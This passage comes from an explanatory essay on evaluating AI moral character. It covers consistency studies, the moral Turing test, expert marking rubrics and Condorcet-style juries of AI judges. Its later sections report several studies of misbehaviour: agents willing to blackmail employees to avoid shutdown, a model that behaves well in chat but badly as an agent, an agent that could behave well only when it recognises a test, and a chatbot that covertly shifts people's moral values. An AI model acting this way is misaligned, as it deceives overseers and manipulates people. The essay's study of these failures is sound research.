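3. So most people don't have such virtues, and for similar reasons they don't have the corresponding vices.
4. Ethical theories in Aristotle's tradition assume that people do have such traits and that the traits explain how they act.
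5. So those theories are in trouble.

The evidence for the second premise comes from famous experiments. In one, 88% of people who had just found a dime in a phone booth helped a stranger pick up dropped papers, compared with 4% of those who hadn't. In another, people heard a crash and a woman's cries of pain from the next room. Of those who were alone, 70% tried to help, compared with 7% of those sitting with a stranger who ignored the noise. In Stanley Milgram's experiment, 65% of participants obeyed orders to give a screaming man what they believed were electric shocks, up to the highest level.

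Harman and Doris's complaint is that a compassionate person's help shouldn't depend on finding a dime. They aren't simply objecting that people behaved badly, since in some conditions most of them behaved well.

Critics have attacked the experiments. Researchers have had trouble replicating the dime study, and bystanders seem more likely to help in real life than in the laboratory. At least one person intervened in 91% of 219 security-camera recordings of public aggression. But the average scene had about 16 bystanders, of whom fewer than four intervened, so most individuals did not help.

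Other critics accept the results and explain them differently. Milgram's participants may have had compassion but mistakenly let a virtue of obedience override it. The people who ignored the cries may have feared embarrassment, which would show that they had traits, though not admirable ones. Rachana Kamtekar objects to the standard in the first premise, because a person's conduct may be consistent given her own values and plans even when it looks erratic to an observer.

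The most common reply denies the fourth premise. Aristotle did not think most people were virtuous. He thought they avoided wrongdoing mainly because they feared punishment, so he would not have been surprised that few people act virtuously in experiments.

Harman and Doris accept that people have "local" traits, such as honesty about taxes. Most of the replies to them are compatible with the modest conclusion that good behaviour in one kind of situation is weaker evidence about other kinds than we usually suppose.

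Two of these replies are weaker for an AI than for people. Changing only the order of two options on a page doesn't bring another virtue into conflict with honesty, and an AI model has no obvious counterpart to the embarrassment of looking foolish in front of a stranger. The evidence about an AI can also be more direct. The dime study compared different people, so it couldn't show how any one person would behave both with and without a dime. A tester can put the same model in both situations hundreds of times, and the model won't remember the earlier trials.

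Consistent character may be rare in people, but it need not be rare in AI systems. If a few people have it, there is no obvious reason a developer couldn't aim for it in an AI and then copy that AI millions of times. We would need measurements to know whether anyone has done so.

### Measuring consistency

Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*, offered an early definition of a trait that refers only to behaviour. Take a sample of a model's answers and compute a score m, such as the percentage that are truthful. The model has the trait s to the extent that the mean squared deviation from s is small over repeated samples:

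E[(m − s)²] = Var(m) + (E[m] − s)².

The deviation is small only if the scores vary little and their average is close to s. A character is a collection of such traits, relative to some range of inputs. In one test, researchers drew 100 yes-or-no questions about attitudes to gay and transgender people, scored the answers, and repeated this 100 times. GPT-4's scores varied less than GPT-3's. They also found that truthfulness and harmfulness sometimes held steady through a conversation and sometimes followed the pattern of the model's earlier replies, so that one bad answer made others more likely.

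A steady score doesn't guarantee steady answers, though. A model that answered 100 two-choice questions at random would nearly always score between 40% and 60%. Later studies therefore test whether a single judgement changes when something irrelevant does.

van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, took 2,939 personal disputes from an internet forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. They gave the disputes to four models from 2024 and 2025, in several versions. Small edits, such as changing the weather, reversed or altered 7.5% of verdicts. This is hardly more than chance, because the models disagreed with themselves in 4% to 13% of cases when asked again. Retelling the story from another point of view changed 24.3%. Some of that may be reasonable, since it can matter who is telling a story. It is harder to excuse the effect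 of the questioning format. Structured formats that differed in such things as whether the model gave its verdict or its explanation first agreed only 67.6% of the time.

Agents do no better. For each of their three simulated jobs, Libert and colleagues wrote five paraphrases at each of five levels of seriousness and ran each combination 100 times. In the worst case, a model almost always took a given action under one wording and almost never under another, a difference of 99 percentage points. Eight of the nine models had a gap of more than 50 points in at least one case. Coherence in one job also didn't carry over to others. On a scale from 0 to 1, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.99 for coherence when dealing with a chemical spill and 0.21 when answering a bank customer's questions about data.

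When Libert and colleagues' results are averaged over the paraphrases, most models' choices either stayed the same or moved in one direction as the stakes rose. Claude Sonnet 4.6 sensibly recommended the upgrade to the confused pensioner 96% of the time at the lowest price and 2% of the time at the highest. Their conclusion that these agents are not yet the kind of thing that could be aligned with any set of values therefore seems too strong. They say two explanations fit the results: the model may have a settled policy that the wording partly obscures, or it may have no policy beyond its sensitivity to wording. More training might fix the first problem, but only restrictions on how people use the agent would help with the second.

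Averaging has its own dangers, as *Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) shows. The researchers asked five models which of two wrongs was worse, using wrongs such as physical harm, unfairness and disloyalty. If a model ranks these wrongs, then whenever it judges A worse than B and B worse than C, it must also judge A worse than C. Each model faced 12 sets of choices, one for each combination of six levels of severity and two orders of presentation. In 36 of the 60 sets, there was a single ranking for which the model gave at least half its probability to the matching choice on every pair. When the threshold was raised to nine-tenths, this was true of only 8 sets. Reversing the order of presentation changed the ranking, or the way ranking failed, in 26 of 30 comparisons.

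Yet when the researchers averaged each model's answers over all 12 sets, four of the five had a neat ranking, with physical harm worst and disloyalty least bad.

| Probability of judging | Original order | Reversed order | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A worse than B | 90% | 30% | 60% |
| B worse than C | 90% | 30% | 60% |
| C worse than A | 90% | 5% | 47.5% |

In the original order, the model's preferences form a cycle, and in the reversed order the cycle runs the other way. Averaging the two gives the ranking A, B, C, which the model followed in neither order. A panel that sees only averages could praise a model for a set of values that appears in none of its conversations. However, Wasson and colleagues switched off the models' reasoning, and models that reason before answering may do better.

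Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) test that possibility, among other things, in *Incoherent Values?*. They built 100 "ladders" of seven statements, each describing a more desirable outcome than the last. For example, a ladder might begin with a polluted river that supports a few hardy fish and end with the river's whole ecosystem restored. They paired every statement with each of 30 fixed statements from other topics and had the model choose between the two 20 times. A model should choose the fully restored river over another outcome at least as often as it chooses the half-restored river over that same outcome. The score is the percentage of ladder comparisons in which the model's preference never falls as the outcome improves.

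| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5 base model | 10.1% | – |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |

Reasoning helped the GPT-5.4 models a great deal, more than size did, but made GLM-4.5 Hybrid worse. When asked to choose between two steps of the same ladder, the models picked the better one about 97% of the time. Their choices did not reliably follow that order when they had to compare each step with something else.

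The test is strict because a single dip fails the whole comparison, but it is also lenient because a model that always chose the outside statement, whatever the step, would pass. Opus 4.6's preferences were notably flat, which may have helped its score. The researchers scored the base model from its word probabilities, which can reveal dips too small to show up in 20 choices. The base model's preferences otherwise followed a smooth trend about as closely as the best models' did, so the gap between 10% and 80% may exaggerate how much coherence post-training adds.

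### Near the training data and far from it

The ladder scores varied widely by topic. Models with reasoning on averaged 89% for statements about life and species but 39% for personal freedom. Lazar hypothesized that the character brought forward by post-training may have coherent preferences on topics close to that training, but that on more distant topics the model may revert to the mix of possible characters it had before. If so, a judge who tested a model only on topics close to its post-training would be assessing a character that might not exist elsewhere.

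Lazar presented this as an idea for the next study, and it remains untested. Ajayi and colleagues themselves suggest another possible explanation for the topic scores. People disagree much more about religion and freedom than about whether species should survive, and a model may simply reproduce the disagreement in the texts it learned from. Researchers could distinguish between the two explanations by testing models on uncontroversial subjects far from those covered in post-training, where only Lazar's hypothesis predicts incoherence.

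Two newer studies bear on how widely trained behaviour generalises, though neither tests the hypothesis directly. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned 120 small models, teaching each a habit, such as flattery or mentioning goblins, under one set of instructions. The habits tended to spread to other instructions when the training instructions evoked a persona close to the model's default, but not when they evoked a more distant one. This suggests that a default character persists beneath the roles a model plays, at least in small models.

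Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained five small models to give unsafe or flattering answers on one subject and measured how often they did the same on others. The two rates followed a simple rule:

Φ⁻¹(p_new) ≈ α + βΦ⁻¹(p_trained).

p_trained and p_new are the rates on the trained and new subjects, and Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on the normal, bell-shaped curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes 1. The slope β measures how strongly changes on the trained subject carry over to the new one. With α = −0.5 and β = 0.5, for example, a model that behaved badly 84% of the time on the trained subject would do so 50% of the time on the new one.

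For a given pair of subjects, roughly the same line fitted models from different families. Flattery carried over almost completely, while unsafe advice usually weakened. So at least some traits, if they weaken at all outside the subject they were trained on, do so by a predictable amount rather than disappearing. A judge of the shop's agent would want a similar line for honesty, relating how often it tells the truth about refunds to how often it tells the truth about warranties or delivery dates. But Mukherjee and colleagues fitted such lines only for bad traits that they had deliberately trained into small models.

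## Experiments in which people judge an AI's moral answers

A model can be perfectly consistent and still be wrong every time, so somebody has to judge whether its moral answers are good. Researchers have often asked members of the public to do this. Many of these experiments derive from a proposal that the philosophers Allen, Varner and Zinser published in 2000.

### The moral Turing test

In Alan Turing's 1950 test, judges question a hidden person and a hidden machine, and the machine passes if the judges can't tell which is which. Allen, Varner and Zinser restricted the questions to morality. Their version doesn't need a marking scheme for a machine's ethics, which would be hard to agree on because people disagree about what makes an act right. If we accept other people as moral agents partly because of how they talk about right and wrong, a machine that talks the same way has some claim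 to be one too.

They recognized that talking about morality isn't the same as behaving morally, so they considered showing the judge descriptions of what a person and a machine had done, with every clue to their identity removed. But a machine that always behaved better than people do would stand out and fail the test. They therefore suggested a comparative version, in which the judge says whether one of the two is less moral than the other. The machine passes if judges don't consider it less moral than the human. This is also closer to what an employer choosing between a person and an AI agent would want to know.

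Thomas and Hussain (2023), in *Moral Attribution in Moral Turing Test*, object that both versions test the wrong skill, since someone can say that it is right to help people in need and never help anybody. They think that descriptions of actions don't solve this problem. That seems too hard on the comparative version, because courts learn about most acts from descriptions, and an accurate description of what a machine did is evidence about its conduct. But the objection is sound against the experiments that followed, which used answers to questions instead of records of actions.

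In *Against the Moral Turing Test* (2016), Arnold and Scheutz added that a test built on imitation is open to deception, since a swindler usually knows what an honest person would say. They wanted designers to make a system's reasoning open to inspection and to verify that it reliably predicts what the system does.

Bohn (2024), in *The Moral Turing Test*, argues that passing the test is sufficient to show that an AI acts morally, although an AI that fails might act morally too. This allows for the machine that fails by being too good, but it doesn't solve the problem of the swindler, who passes. Bohn's claim is easiest to accept if "acting morally" means moral performance and the test covers a great deal of conduct, and hardest to accept if the test is a short interview.

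### Blind comparisons

Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, ran what they believed was the first systematic trial of either version. They took ten short descriptions of misbehaviour, from a robbery at gunpoint to wearing a T-shirt to a funeral, and asked 68 philosophy undergraduates why each act was or wasn't wrong. They put the same questions to GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time, and kept its first answer to each question along with the best student answer. In the robbery case, the student wrote that the man had hurt an innocent, hard-working person just to feed his addiction, while GPT-4 wrote about the victim's right to safety and personal autonomy.

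A representative sample of 299 US adults completed the survey, and 286 passed the checks on attention and understanding. They compared the answers in pairs. They weren't told that a machine had written any of the answers, and only seven guessed it. They preferred GPT-4's answers on seven of ten qualities, including virtue, fairness and trustworthiness, and showed no reliable preference on compassion, emotion or bias, so GPT-4 passed the comparative test.

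GPT-4 passed, but its lead over the student was much smaller for moral qualities than for intelligence. For each quality, Aharoni and colleagues counted the pairs in which a participant preferred GPT-4 and subtracted those in which the participant preferred the student. GPT-4's average lead was 3.0 pairs for intelligence, 1.2 for virtue and 1.1 for being the better person.

The researchers then revealed that a chatbot had written one answer in each pair, and asked which. About 80% of participants identified the chatbot's answer in more than half of the pairs, compared with 38% if everyone had been guessing, and the group did better than chance on nine of the ten pairs. So GPT-4 failed the basic test and passed the comparative one, a combination Allen, Varner and Zinser had worried about. Participants may have recognized GPT-4's answers because they were better, but wording and length may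 also have helped, since 70% of participants mentioned word choice and 70% mentioned length.

Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2024), in *The Moral Turing Test*, used two older models from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 family and told their 230 raters from the start that some answers came from AI. The raters identified the source correctly 64% of the time for one model and 71% for the other. When the researchers had a model shorten the AI answers and add typing errors, the rate fell below 60% but stayed above chance.

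People agreed more with the human answers than with the AI's on questions with no moral content, such as whether to wait for a promotion before buying a computer. They agreed more with the AI's answers on dilemmas in which someone must do the harm in person, such as pushing a man off a bridge to stop a runaway boxcar. There was no clear difference on dilemmas in which someone causes the harm indirectly, such as by diverting the boxcar.

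Raters agreed less with answers they believed an AI had written, regardless of who had actually written them. This may reflect prejudice against AI, or raters may have concluded that a machine wrote an answer because they disliked it. Garcia and colleagues suggest that some raters in their study who agreed with an answer may have credited it to a human to avoid siding with a machine. An experimenter could separate these explanations by randomly labeling answers "human" or "AI".

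Undergraduates and paid volunteers are not a demanding standard to compare an AI with. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which Danica Dillion and colleagues found that an AI model rivalled an expert ethicist in *perceived* moral expertise. How much this tells us depends on whether the people judging can recognise moral expertise, and some evidence suggests they can't.

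### Finding what matters in a messy case

Anyone who writes a moral dilemma for a test makes many of the moral judgments in advance. The writer leaves out irrelevant details, uses verbs like "steal" that imply wrongdoing, and ends with a choice between two options. Snoswell and colleagues surveyed 69 evaluations of AI ethics from 2020 to 2025 and found that almost all used cases prepared this way. By their assessment, only one required the model to find the morally relevant details in unfiltered information, and only three tested whether a model could recognize that it needed more information.

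Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, tried to measure how much this preparation helps. They gave six models from 2024 and early 2025 twelve published cases and asked them to identify the morally relevant features, explain how much each mattered and why, reach a conclusion, and list what other information would help. Members of the public answered the same questions, and the researchers kept the best human answer to each case. Then 590 other people compared answers in pairs. The questions called the writer of each answer a "participant", whether human or AI.

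To turn these comparisons into scores, Kilov and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry model, which chess players would find familiar. It gives each competitor a strength s, and the probability that A beats B is

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B)).

On a scale where the human answers have a strength of zero, GPT-4o scored 0.33 at identifying what mattered, which means raters would prefer its answer to the human one about 58% of the time. No model did significantly worse than the humans on any measure.

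The second experiment used twelve cases from an unpublished collection, with the morally loaded language removed and the important features hidden among irrelevant details. This time, three of the six models did significantly worse than the humans at identifying what mattered. By the same formula, Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have beaten the human answer 53% of the time in the first experiment but only 41% of the time in the second. The models still did about as well as people at giving reasons and drawing conclusions.

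This supports the suspicion that tidy cases make AI models look better than they are, although the reversal is modest. The percentages are not far from 50%, and three models did not fall significantly below the humans. The second experiment also used different cases and different human answers, so part of the change could come from stronger human competitors. A better design would add the clutter to the same cases. Newer work also supports the suspicion, however. Zhu and Lazar cite a 2026 study by Shaw and colleagues in which incidental emotional context shifted models' moral judgements by more than 30%, even in cases with little ambiguity.

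Kilov and colleagues also recruited professional moral philosophers for the second experiment, expecting them to win. Raters scored the philosophers no higher than the lay people on any of the five questions. Philosophical training may not help with everyday dilemmas, or it may help in ways the raters couldn't see. If the raters couldn't see it, they might also miss the difference between a model that reasons well and one that only sounds as if it does. Raters picked the same winner about 73% of the time, so they weren't choosing at random, but they could all have been responding to the wrong thing.

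### Marking by experts

If lay raters can't recognise good moral reasoning, experts could write down beforehand what a good answer should contain. *MoReBench* (2025), by Yu Ying Chiu and colleagues, contains 1,000 dilemmas with 23,018 such criteria. Fifty-three people with training or professional experience in moral philosophy wrote the criteria, and a second expert reviewed each list. In most of the dilemmas someone asks the AI for advice. In the rest the AI must decide for itself, for example whether to bend reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children.

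Each criterion has a weight, from +3 for a point that is critical to a good answer to −3 for a critical fault. An answer satisfies a positive criterion by making the point and a negative one by avoiding the fault. In effect, the score is

score = (sum of the sizes of the weights satisfied) / (sum of the sizes of all the weights).

Suppose a list has three criteria with weights +3, +2 and −3. An answer that meets the first criterion, misses the second and avoids the fault described in the third scores 6/8, or 75%.

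The marker that applied the experts' criteria was an AI model, GPT-oss-120b. Chiu and colleagues checked it against human experts on about 7,000 decisions, and it scored 76 out of 100 on F1, a standard measure that penalizes both missed points and false ones. The best marker they tried scored 77 and cost eighty times as much.

Chiu and colleagues mainly marked the models' reasoning text. Across 14 models, the reasoning met on average 81% of the criteria about avoiding harmful or illegal advice, but only 48% of those about weighing one consideration against another. In a dilemma about AI chess tutors, Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning left out the risk that pupils who rely on the tutor will think less for themselves and so do worse in their next tournament. The scores were almost unrelated to the models' results in mathematics or programming.

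Zhu and Lazar scored 13 models, many of them newer, and got overall results between 63% and 75%. They argue that these scores, which may look mediocre, reflect how the test works and are poor evidence of the quality of the models' moral reasoning.

Zhu and Lazar's first complaint is that the philosophers and the models had different tasks. The philosophers listed everything a good answer might mention, while the models wrote an answer, and a sensible answer doesn't mention everything. So Zhu and Lazar had seven models write lists of criteria for 100 of the dilemmas, and checked how much of the philosophers' lists the models' lists covered.

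| Model | Score for its own analysis | Coverage of the philosophers' criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.9% | 89.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.2% | 88.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.9% | 83.6% |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 53.5% | 86.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 54.1% | 85.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 58.4% | 83.1% |
| LLaMA 3.2 3B | 54.4% | 81.2% |

The models' lists also contained points that the philosophers had left out. On 100 dilemmas chosen to favour the philosophers, Zhu and Lazar counted 5,748 points that only a model had made, across eleven models, and 2,542 that only a philosopher had made. Most of the models' surplus was advice about how to reason or act sensibly, such as separating facts from assumptions. Zhu and Lazar accept that some philosophers wouldn't count this as moral content. The philosophers had slightly more points about consequences, harms and benefits, with 917 to the models' 878.

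They also criticize how the philosophers wrote the criteria. Many criteria combined several demands or required a point in an unusually specific form, although the instructions had asked for points that most good answers would include. GPT-5.4 flagged and rewrote criteria that broke this rule, and Gemini 3.1 Pro checked the rewrites. This changed 44% of the criteria and raised the average score from 70.9% to 89.3%. Both models were also among those being scored, which could have biased the rewrites, but neither model's score rose much more than the average.

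Zhu and Lazar seem to be right on their main point, that a score of 70% doesn't show that a model has overlooked 30% of what matters. They add that we can't tell whether such a score is below the human level unless people write the same analyses. *MoReBench* itself has the nearest thing to a human comparison. To check the criteria, Chiu and colleagues asked experts to write high-quality reasoning of about 500 words on 30 of the dilemmas. This reasoning scored 0.53 out of 1 on average. A second group of experts, who argued for the opposite conclusions, scored 0.55. These scores are close, which suggests that the criteria don't favour one side of a dilemma. The scores also show that careful experts can fall far short of full marks.

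The case for the models' competence is weaker, because the new measures hardly distinguish strong models from weak ones. Mistral 7B, a tiny model by current standards, covered more of the philosophers' criteria than Gemini 2.5 Pro. After the rewriting, Gemma 3 4B, another tiny model, scored 89.0%, while GPT-5.4 scored 89.9% and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 84.2%. Either it is easy to list the moral considerations in a written dilemma, or the marking has become so generous that almost any sensible text passes.

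Listing considerations is also the easier part of moral reasoning. Two doctors may name the same risks and benefits, yet one may recommend the wrong operation. Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that their method can't test whether a model's recommendation follows from its reasons, or whether the model would notice what matters in a messier setting.

### What raters may be rewarding

Answer length is the most obvious thing that could distort the scores, because a longer answer has more chances to satisfy a criterion. Chiu and colleagues therefore also reported a corrected score, which multiplies the ordinary score by 1,000 and divides it by the model's average answer length in characters. Before the correction, the largest model didn't score highest in any of the five model families tested, because smaller models wrote out more of their reasoning. After it, the largest model scored highest in four.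 Neither ranking is clearly right, since some dilemmas deserve a long answer.

It is less clear whether length sways lay raters. In Aharoni and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4's answers averaged 405 characters, compared with 324 for the students' answers, even though the researchers had given GPT-4 a length limit. But Garcia and colleagues found that length and typing errors affected people's guesses about who had written an answer, not whether they agreed with it. Making the AI answers shorter and sloppier also didn't significantly change the gap in agreement between AI and human answers. This is some evidence that polish alone doesn't make people agree with an answer, at least with GPT-3.5.

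An answer's tone may influence raters more than its tidiness. Kilov and colleagues acknowledge that differences in style may have influenced their raters, and suggest having a model rewrite the human answers so that all the answers sound alike. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) reports that an AI model's reasons for its moral judgements can change people's own judgements, partly because the AI comes across as unbiased and "ethically literate". People may assume something similar before they see an AI's answers. In *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026), a study of 302 people, participants were more willing to have AI check whether others were complying with moral standards than to have it make moral decisions. A common reason for trusting AI to do the checking was the belief that it has no ulterior motives. A juror who believes this has prejudged one of the questions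 that the jury is supposed to examine.

Raters also favor answers that match their own views. In Aharoni and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4 led by 2.1 pairs on "which response do you agree with more?", almost twice its lead on virtue. Garcia and colleagues' measure averaged agreement with the yes-or-no verdict and agreement with the explanation, so an answer could score higher by reaching the popular verdict. Words like "save" and "deaths", typical of arguments for sacrificing one person to rescue several, predicted disagreement, while "murder" predicted agreement.

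Some researchers explicitly judge a model's moral answers by how well they agree with people's. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) describes a study in which GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios had a correlation of 0.95 with people's. A correlation shows only that the two sets of ratings rise and fall together, so a model that rated every act two points more harshly than people do could still have a correlation of 1. Kilov and colleagues object more fundamentally that a system that perfectly predicted people's answers to mathematics questions would reproduce their mistakes, and nobody would call it good at mathematics. People's moral judgments can be mistaken too. Huckleberry Finn's neighbours, for example, would all have thought it wrong of him to help Jim escape slavery.

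An AI can change the standards of the people judging it. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) describes an experiment in which 53 people rated moral scenarios and then discussed some of them with a chatbot instructed to shift their judgements. Their ratings moved in the direction it pushed, whether towards strictness or leniency, and the effect was larger two weeks later. An ordinary chatbot had no such effect. The participants found the two chatbots equally likable and convincing, and didn't realise that one was trying to persuade them. The sample is small, and an AI being judged might not be trying to persuade anyone. Still, panel members who want to interview an AI before judging it would be wise to write down their own moral views first.

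### From answers to actions

Even if none of this misled the raters and a model's answers really were excellent, we would still know little about how an agent built on that model would act, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young argue. One widely used test includes a question that even a very negligent babysitter would almost certainly get right. The model is told that it is babysitting and must choose between exposing the child to something potentially lethal and keeping the child safe and entertained.

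Their argument borrows the idea of construct validity from psychology. A questionnaire about extraversion is valid only if people who score high on it really do behave like extraverts. Similarly, a questionnaire about an AI model's ethics is a measure of its conduct only if good answers go with good conduct. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young say that anyone who reads the scores in this way is relying on two assumptions:

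1. **Scaffold-generalization:** the model's answers to described cases carry over to what it does in real situations when software connects it to tools.
2. **Situation-generalization:** its behaviour carries over across the real situations that matter.

They direct most of their criticism at the first, which they think researchers have neglected. An agent may get no explicit moral question and no list of options, as in their example of the cheerful office email about an upgrade. It makes its own plan, possibly from steps that each look harmless, and adapts as it sees the results of each step. Its software may also give it a memory and prompt it to make plans, which changes how it decides.

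The answers may also be unreliable as forecasts of a model's behavior, because models are sensitive to how a question is worded. If one wording of a situation leads a model to answer that it would report a fraud, and another leads it to answer that it wouldn't, at least one of the forecasts is wrong.

Some of the evidence that Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite is not relevant here. For example, a simple scaffold raised one model's success at a number puzzle from about 7% to as much as 74%. This shows that scaffolding changes what a system can do, but a judge of its ethics needs to know whether scaffolding changes what it tends to do. Other findings are more relevant. In one experiment, the users' requests were harmless, but agents built on models from all the leading developers were willing, in up to 96% of cases, to blackmail employees to avoid being shut down. In another, researchers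 gave a badly behaved model standard training based on human ratings. Afterwards it behaved well in chat tests, but not when it carried out tasks as an agent. This is the most direct evidence against the first assumption, because the same model gave good answers and acted badly.

Nobody knows how large the gap between models' moral answers and their behavior usually is, as Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young acknowledge. Researchers could measure it the way psychologists test a new questionnaire. They would score the answers of many models, place agents built on those models in matching situations with no cue that a moral question is involved, and check whether the models that gave the best answers also behave best as agents.

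## When a jury's verdict can be relied on

One rater can easily misjudge a model's ethics, perhaps because its style is pleasing or it agrees with the rater's views. The natural remedy is to ask more people and hope that their mistakes cancel out. In 1785 the French mathematician and philosopher Condorcet worked out when they do.

### Condorcet's theorem

Suppose a jury of n people, where n is an odd number, decides a yes-or-no question by majority vote. One answer is correct, each juror has the same probability p of giving it, and whether one juror is right has no bearing on whether another is. The probability that the majority is right is then

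P = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over k from (n + 1)/2 to n.

Here k is the number of jurors who are right, and C(n, k) is the number of ways of choosing k jurors out of n. With 11 jurors, k runs from 6 to 11. If each juror is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 75% of the time with 11 jurors and 98% with 101. If each juror is right only 40% of the time, those figures fall to about 25% and 2%.

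Adding two jurors to a jury shows why size has this effect. They can change the verdict only if it was decided by one vote, with the other original jurors evenly split. With p = 0.6, they correct a wrong verdict if the deciding juror was wrong and both new jurors are right, which has a probability of 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 14.4%. They overturn a right verdict if the deciding juror was right and both new jurors are wrong, which has a probability of 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 9.6%. Each added pair therefore makes the jury more likely to be right. With p = 0.4, the two probabilities are swapped, so each added pair makes the jury less likely to be right.

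Condorcet's jury theorem assumes that the question has a correct answer, that jurors do better than chance, and that their errors are independent. All three assumptions are doubtful when the question is whether an AI is good.

### Jurors who make the same mistakes

Jurors who never speak to each other can still make the same mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that anything that influences several votes, such as a shared witness, a shared set of concepts or a hot courtroom, tends to make them right or wrong together. Panelists judging an AI agent will usually read the same transcripts, so a misleading one may mislead them all.

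Suppose the evidence points the right way in 80% of cases, and each juror is then right 70% of the time. In the other 20% it points the wrong way, and each juror is right 30% of the time. A single juror is right 62% of the time overall. Condorcet's formula would give 101 such jurors a better than 99% chance of a correct majority, but the majority would actually be right only 80% of the time. A million jurors would do no better, because a large jury almost always gets the misleading cases wrong.

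Having each juror test the agent separately would keep them from all depending on the same evidence, but the tests could still all fail for the same reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of doctors who each test a patient for a virus, when something about the patient's body could make all the tests unreliable. Similarly, an agent that recognised tests and behaved well in them could fool every juror.

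AI models are tempting jurors because they are cheap and can read thousands of transcripts. But they have learned from much the same text by much the same methods. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how far this makes them err together. Nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. Kohli counted an answer as correct if it matched the majority of 100 people, and then calculated how many independent votes the panel was worth:

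effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, which is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err together. The formula comes from the variance of an average. Averaging k independent votes divides the variance by k, but if the votes are correlated, the variance of the average is (1 + (k − 1)φ)/k times that of one vote. The formula gives the smaller number of independent votes whose average would have the same variance.

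Kohli found that φ was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9/4.128, or 2.18, independent votes. If φ stayed the same, a panel of any size would be worth no more than 1/0.391, or about 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge was right 71.8% of the time. Judges with the same individual accuracies but independent errors would have reached about 94%. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independence would predict about 0.02%.

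Choosing models from different developers didn't solve the problem, since the two most strongly correlated judges were Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Having the judges reason before answering raised the correlation to 0.456 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%. Kohli tried more sophisticated ways of combining the votes, such as giving accurate judges more weight, but of the methods that worked consistently, none closed more than 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would achieve.

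Comparing a panel with its best member is a little unfair, because we can't identify the best member without knowing the right answers. The average judge in Kohli's panel was right about 67.5% of the time, so using the panel was better than picking one judge at random. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used AI judges to check online shops' product descriptions, reports a more favourable result. Its panel beat every one of its 21 judges, even though together they were worth only about 2.6 independent votes. Correlated judges can still be worth combining, but they add much less than their number suggests.

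People seem less likely than the models to make the same mistakes as one another. Kohli estimates that ten people drawn from the pool that supplied the correct answers are equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, depending on the set of questions, while the nine models are equivalent to between 2.2 and 2.5. This comparison favours people, though, because the correct answer is whatever most of the pool chose, so a majority of the pool can't be wrong about a pair of sentences, even though all nine models can be. On ethical questions, a majority of people can be wrong too.

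Deciding whether one sentence follows from another is also very different from judging character. Picking the better of two AI answers is closer to what an ethics panel does, and when Kohli's judges did this the result was similar, with the panel worth 1.99 votes. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on moral questions themselves. Three leading models judged 500 short moral cases and chose the grounds for many of their verdicts from a list that included harm, honesty and promise-keeping. Three people from a group of five also judged each case, using the same method.

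Each model matched the human majority 88% or 89% of the time. If their departures from that majority had been independent, two models would have agreed about 80% of the time, but they agreed 91% of the time. The models also picked similar principles when judging everyday wrongs. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap averaged 0.69 between two models, 0.42 between two people, and 0.35 between a model and a person. In one case, someone says he needn't pay cash at a toll booth because he stole the car. Everyone rejected this excuse, but two of the three people called it irrelevant, while every model called it morally wrong.

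The human group was tiny, and its members had similar Central European backgrounds. The results also don't show whether the models shared errors or insights when they disagreed with the human majority. Either way, a jury of such models would probably share one moral outlook, with no member to question it.

Trial jurors talk before they vote, which makes their votes less independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that talking usually helps anyway, because jurors learn of evidence and arguments they had missed. But discussion can also spread one persuasive juror's mistake. A panel could guard against this by recording everyone's vote before and after the discussion, which would reveal any sudden rush to one side.

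### How often juries are right

It is hard to check whether jurors do better than chance when nobody knows the correct verdict. For a second opinion, Spencer (2006), in *Estimating the Accuracy of Jury Verdicts*, used two American studies in which judges recorded how they would have decided criminal cases that juries were trying. Judge and jury agreed in 80% of cases across more than 3,500 trials from the 1950s, and in 77% of 290 trials from 2000 and 2001. Given how often each favoured conviction, they would have agreed 62% of the time by chance.

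Suppose that judge and jury are each right with probability p and that their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement is

p² + (1 − p)².

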